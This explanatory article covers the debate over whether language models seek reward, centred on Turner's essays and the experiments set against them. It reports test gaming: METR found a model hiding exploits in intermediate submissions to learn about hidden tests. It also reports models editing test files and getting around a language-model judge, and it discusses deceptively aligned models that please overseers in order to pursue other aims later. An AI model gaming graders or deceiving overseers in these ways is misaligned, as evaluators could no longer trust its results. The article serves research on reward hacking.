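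METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests it would later have to pass. It was clearly directing effort at its grader, but a wish to pass the tests could explain this as well as a wish for reward.

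### Reward as an end or as a means

Højmark and colleagues do not claim to know why a model follows its grader. One model might value approval for its own sake, and another might seek it to avoid having its goals changed. Both would side with the grader over OpenAI's leadership in the promise task. One researcher who had studied o3's reasoning concluded that nobody could tell what the model wanted, and said that many people dismissed it as less worrying because they thought it only wanted reward in the current episode.

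If the grader loses its power over the model, a model that wants approval might keep looking for signs of what a grader would like, whereas a deceptively aligned one might stop. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from the same team, considers deceptively aligned models the strongest reason to expect that reward-seeking makes a model harder to align, since such a model would please its overseers now to accomplish something else later.

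A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it seeks reward. Turner notes that a sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" has at least four explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating a stereotype, learned in pretraining, of how AIs think. It may want reward for some further purpose, or it may want reward itself. The 2022 essay argued against only the last of these.

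#### Turner's defence

Turner argues that the many reports of language models cheating do not refute the essay's claim. Part of the confusion comes from the term "reward hacking", which since 2016 has covered both gaming a specification and interfering with the reward signal. On Turner's reading, a model that hardcodes answers wants to pass the tests, so it would gain nothing by setting a reward value in memory to its maximum if the tests still failed. Some critics reply that language models cheat because they do optimize reward.

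The promise experiment weakens the narrow version of Turner's defence. A model whose only goal was to pass tests should have used the restricted tool whatever it had read about honesty in the documents, since the tests would fail without it. The late checkpoint nearly always declined to use the tool when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its behaviour therefore matched the grader's supposed preferences even where these conflicted with finishing the task. But the documents also presented honesty as conduct that an authority considered good, and the model never had to choose between honest work and control of the reward signal.

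One commenter on Turner's 2025 defence doubted that o3 would seize its own reward signal if it could, and agreed that the evidence counts against pure reward optimizers. But the commenter thought the evidence also suggests that training may make sufficiently capable systems partly like the fitness-seekers that Mallen and Shlegeris describe, and that these would be unsafe for similar reasons.

#### What would prove Turner wrong

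Turner's 2025 prediction about reward optimizers would fail if someone published a credible result that met all its conditions. The system would have to choose reward over the task in more than 70 per cent of cases across varied tasks, learn this preference from standard training, and try to influence the reward signal. Deceiving whatever assigns the reward or changing stored reward values would count as influencing the signal.

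The experiments above each meet some of these conditions at best.

| Result | Prefers reward to the task | Comes from standard training | Interferes with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model of Denison and colleagues | No | No, its training deliberately rewarded gaming | Yes, in 0.14 per cent of trials |
| The model of MacDiarmid and colleagues | Not tested | Partly, since researchers told it about the tricks | Mostly gaming |
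| The late o3 checkpoint | Partly, in the honesty tasks | Largely | No |
| Redwood's models | Not tested across varied tasks | Partly, in tasks that allowed cheating | Arguably, by editing test files |

Redwood's models come closest to meeting the last condition. Højmark and colleagues also tested them on problems that each included an impossible test, so no honest program could pass every test. As in Turner's choice, the model can either write good code and fail or cheat and pass. The models continued to cheat after learning the new documents. However, the problems were all in Python, so the tasks were far from varied, and the models had practised this kind of cheating in training.

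Later work may be stronger evidence against the prediction. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026), which Turner co-authored, cites a 2026 Anthropic study as evidence that models trained against a language model judge can learn to get around the judge by acting on their environment. Disabling or deceiving a judge would count as interfering with the reward signal, but it would refute the prediction only if the result also met the other conditions.

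Turner made a second, more demanding prediction about where such a preference would come from. To show that a reward optimizer was not just imitating the AIs in its pretraining text, researchers could repeat the result with a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI. They could also show that the preference persisted after they removed the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or show by a credible analysis that reinforcement learning alone had produced it. None of the experiments on o3, gpt-oss-120b or Claude included any of these tests, and the documents that made the o3 measurements possible gave the model more text about what graders reward.
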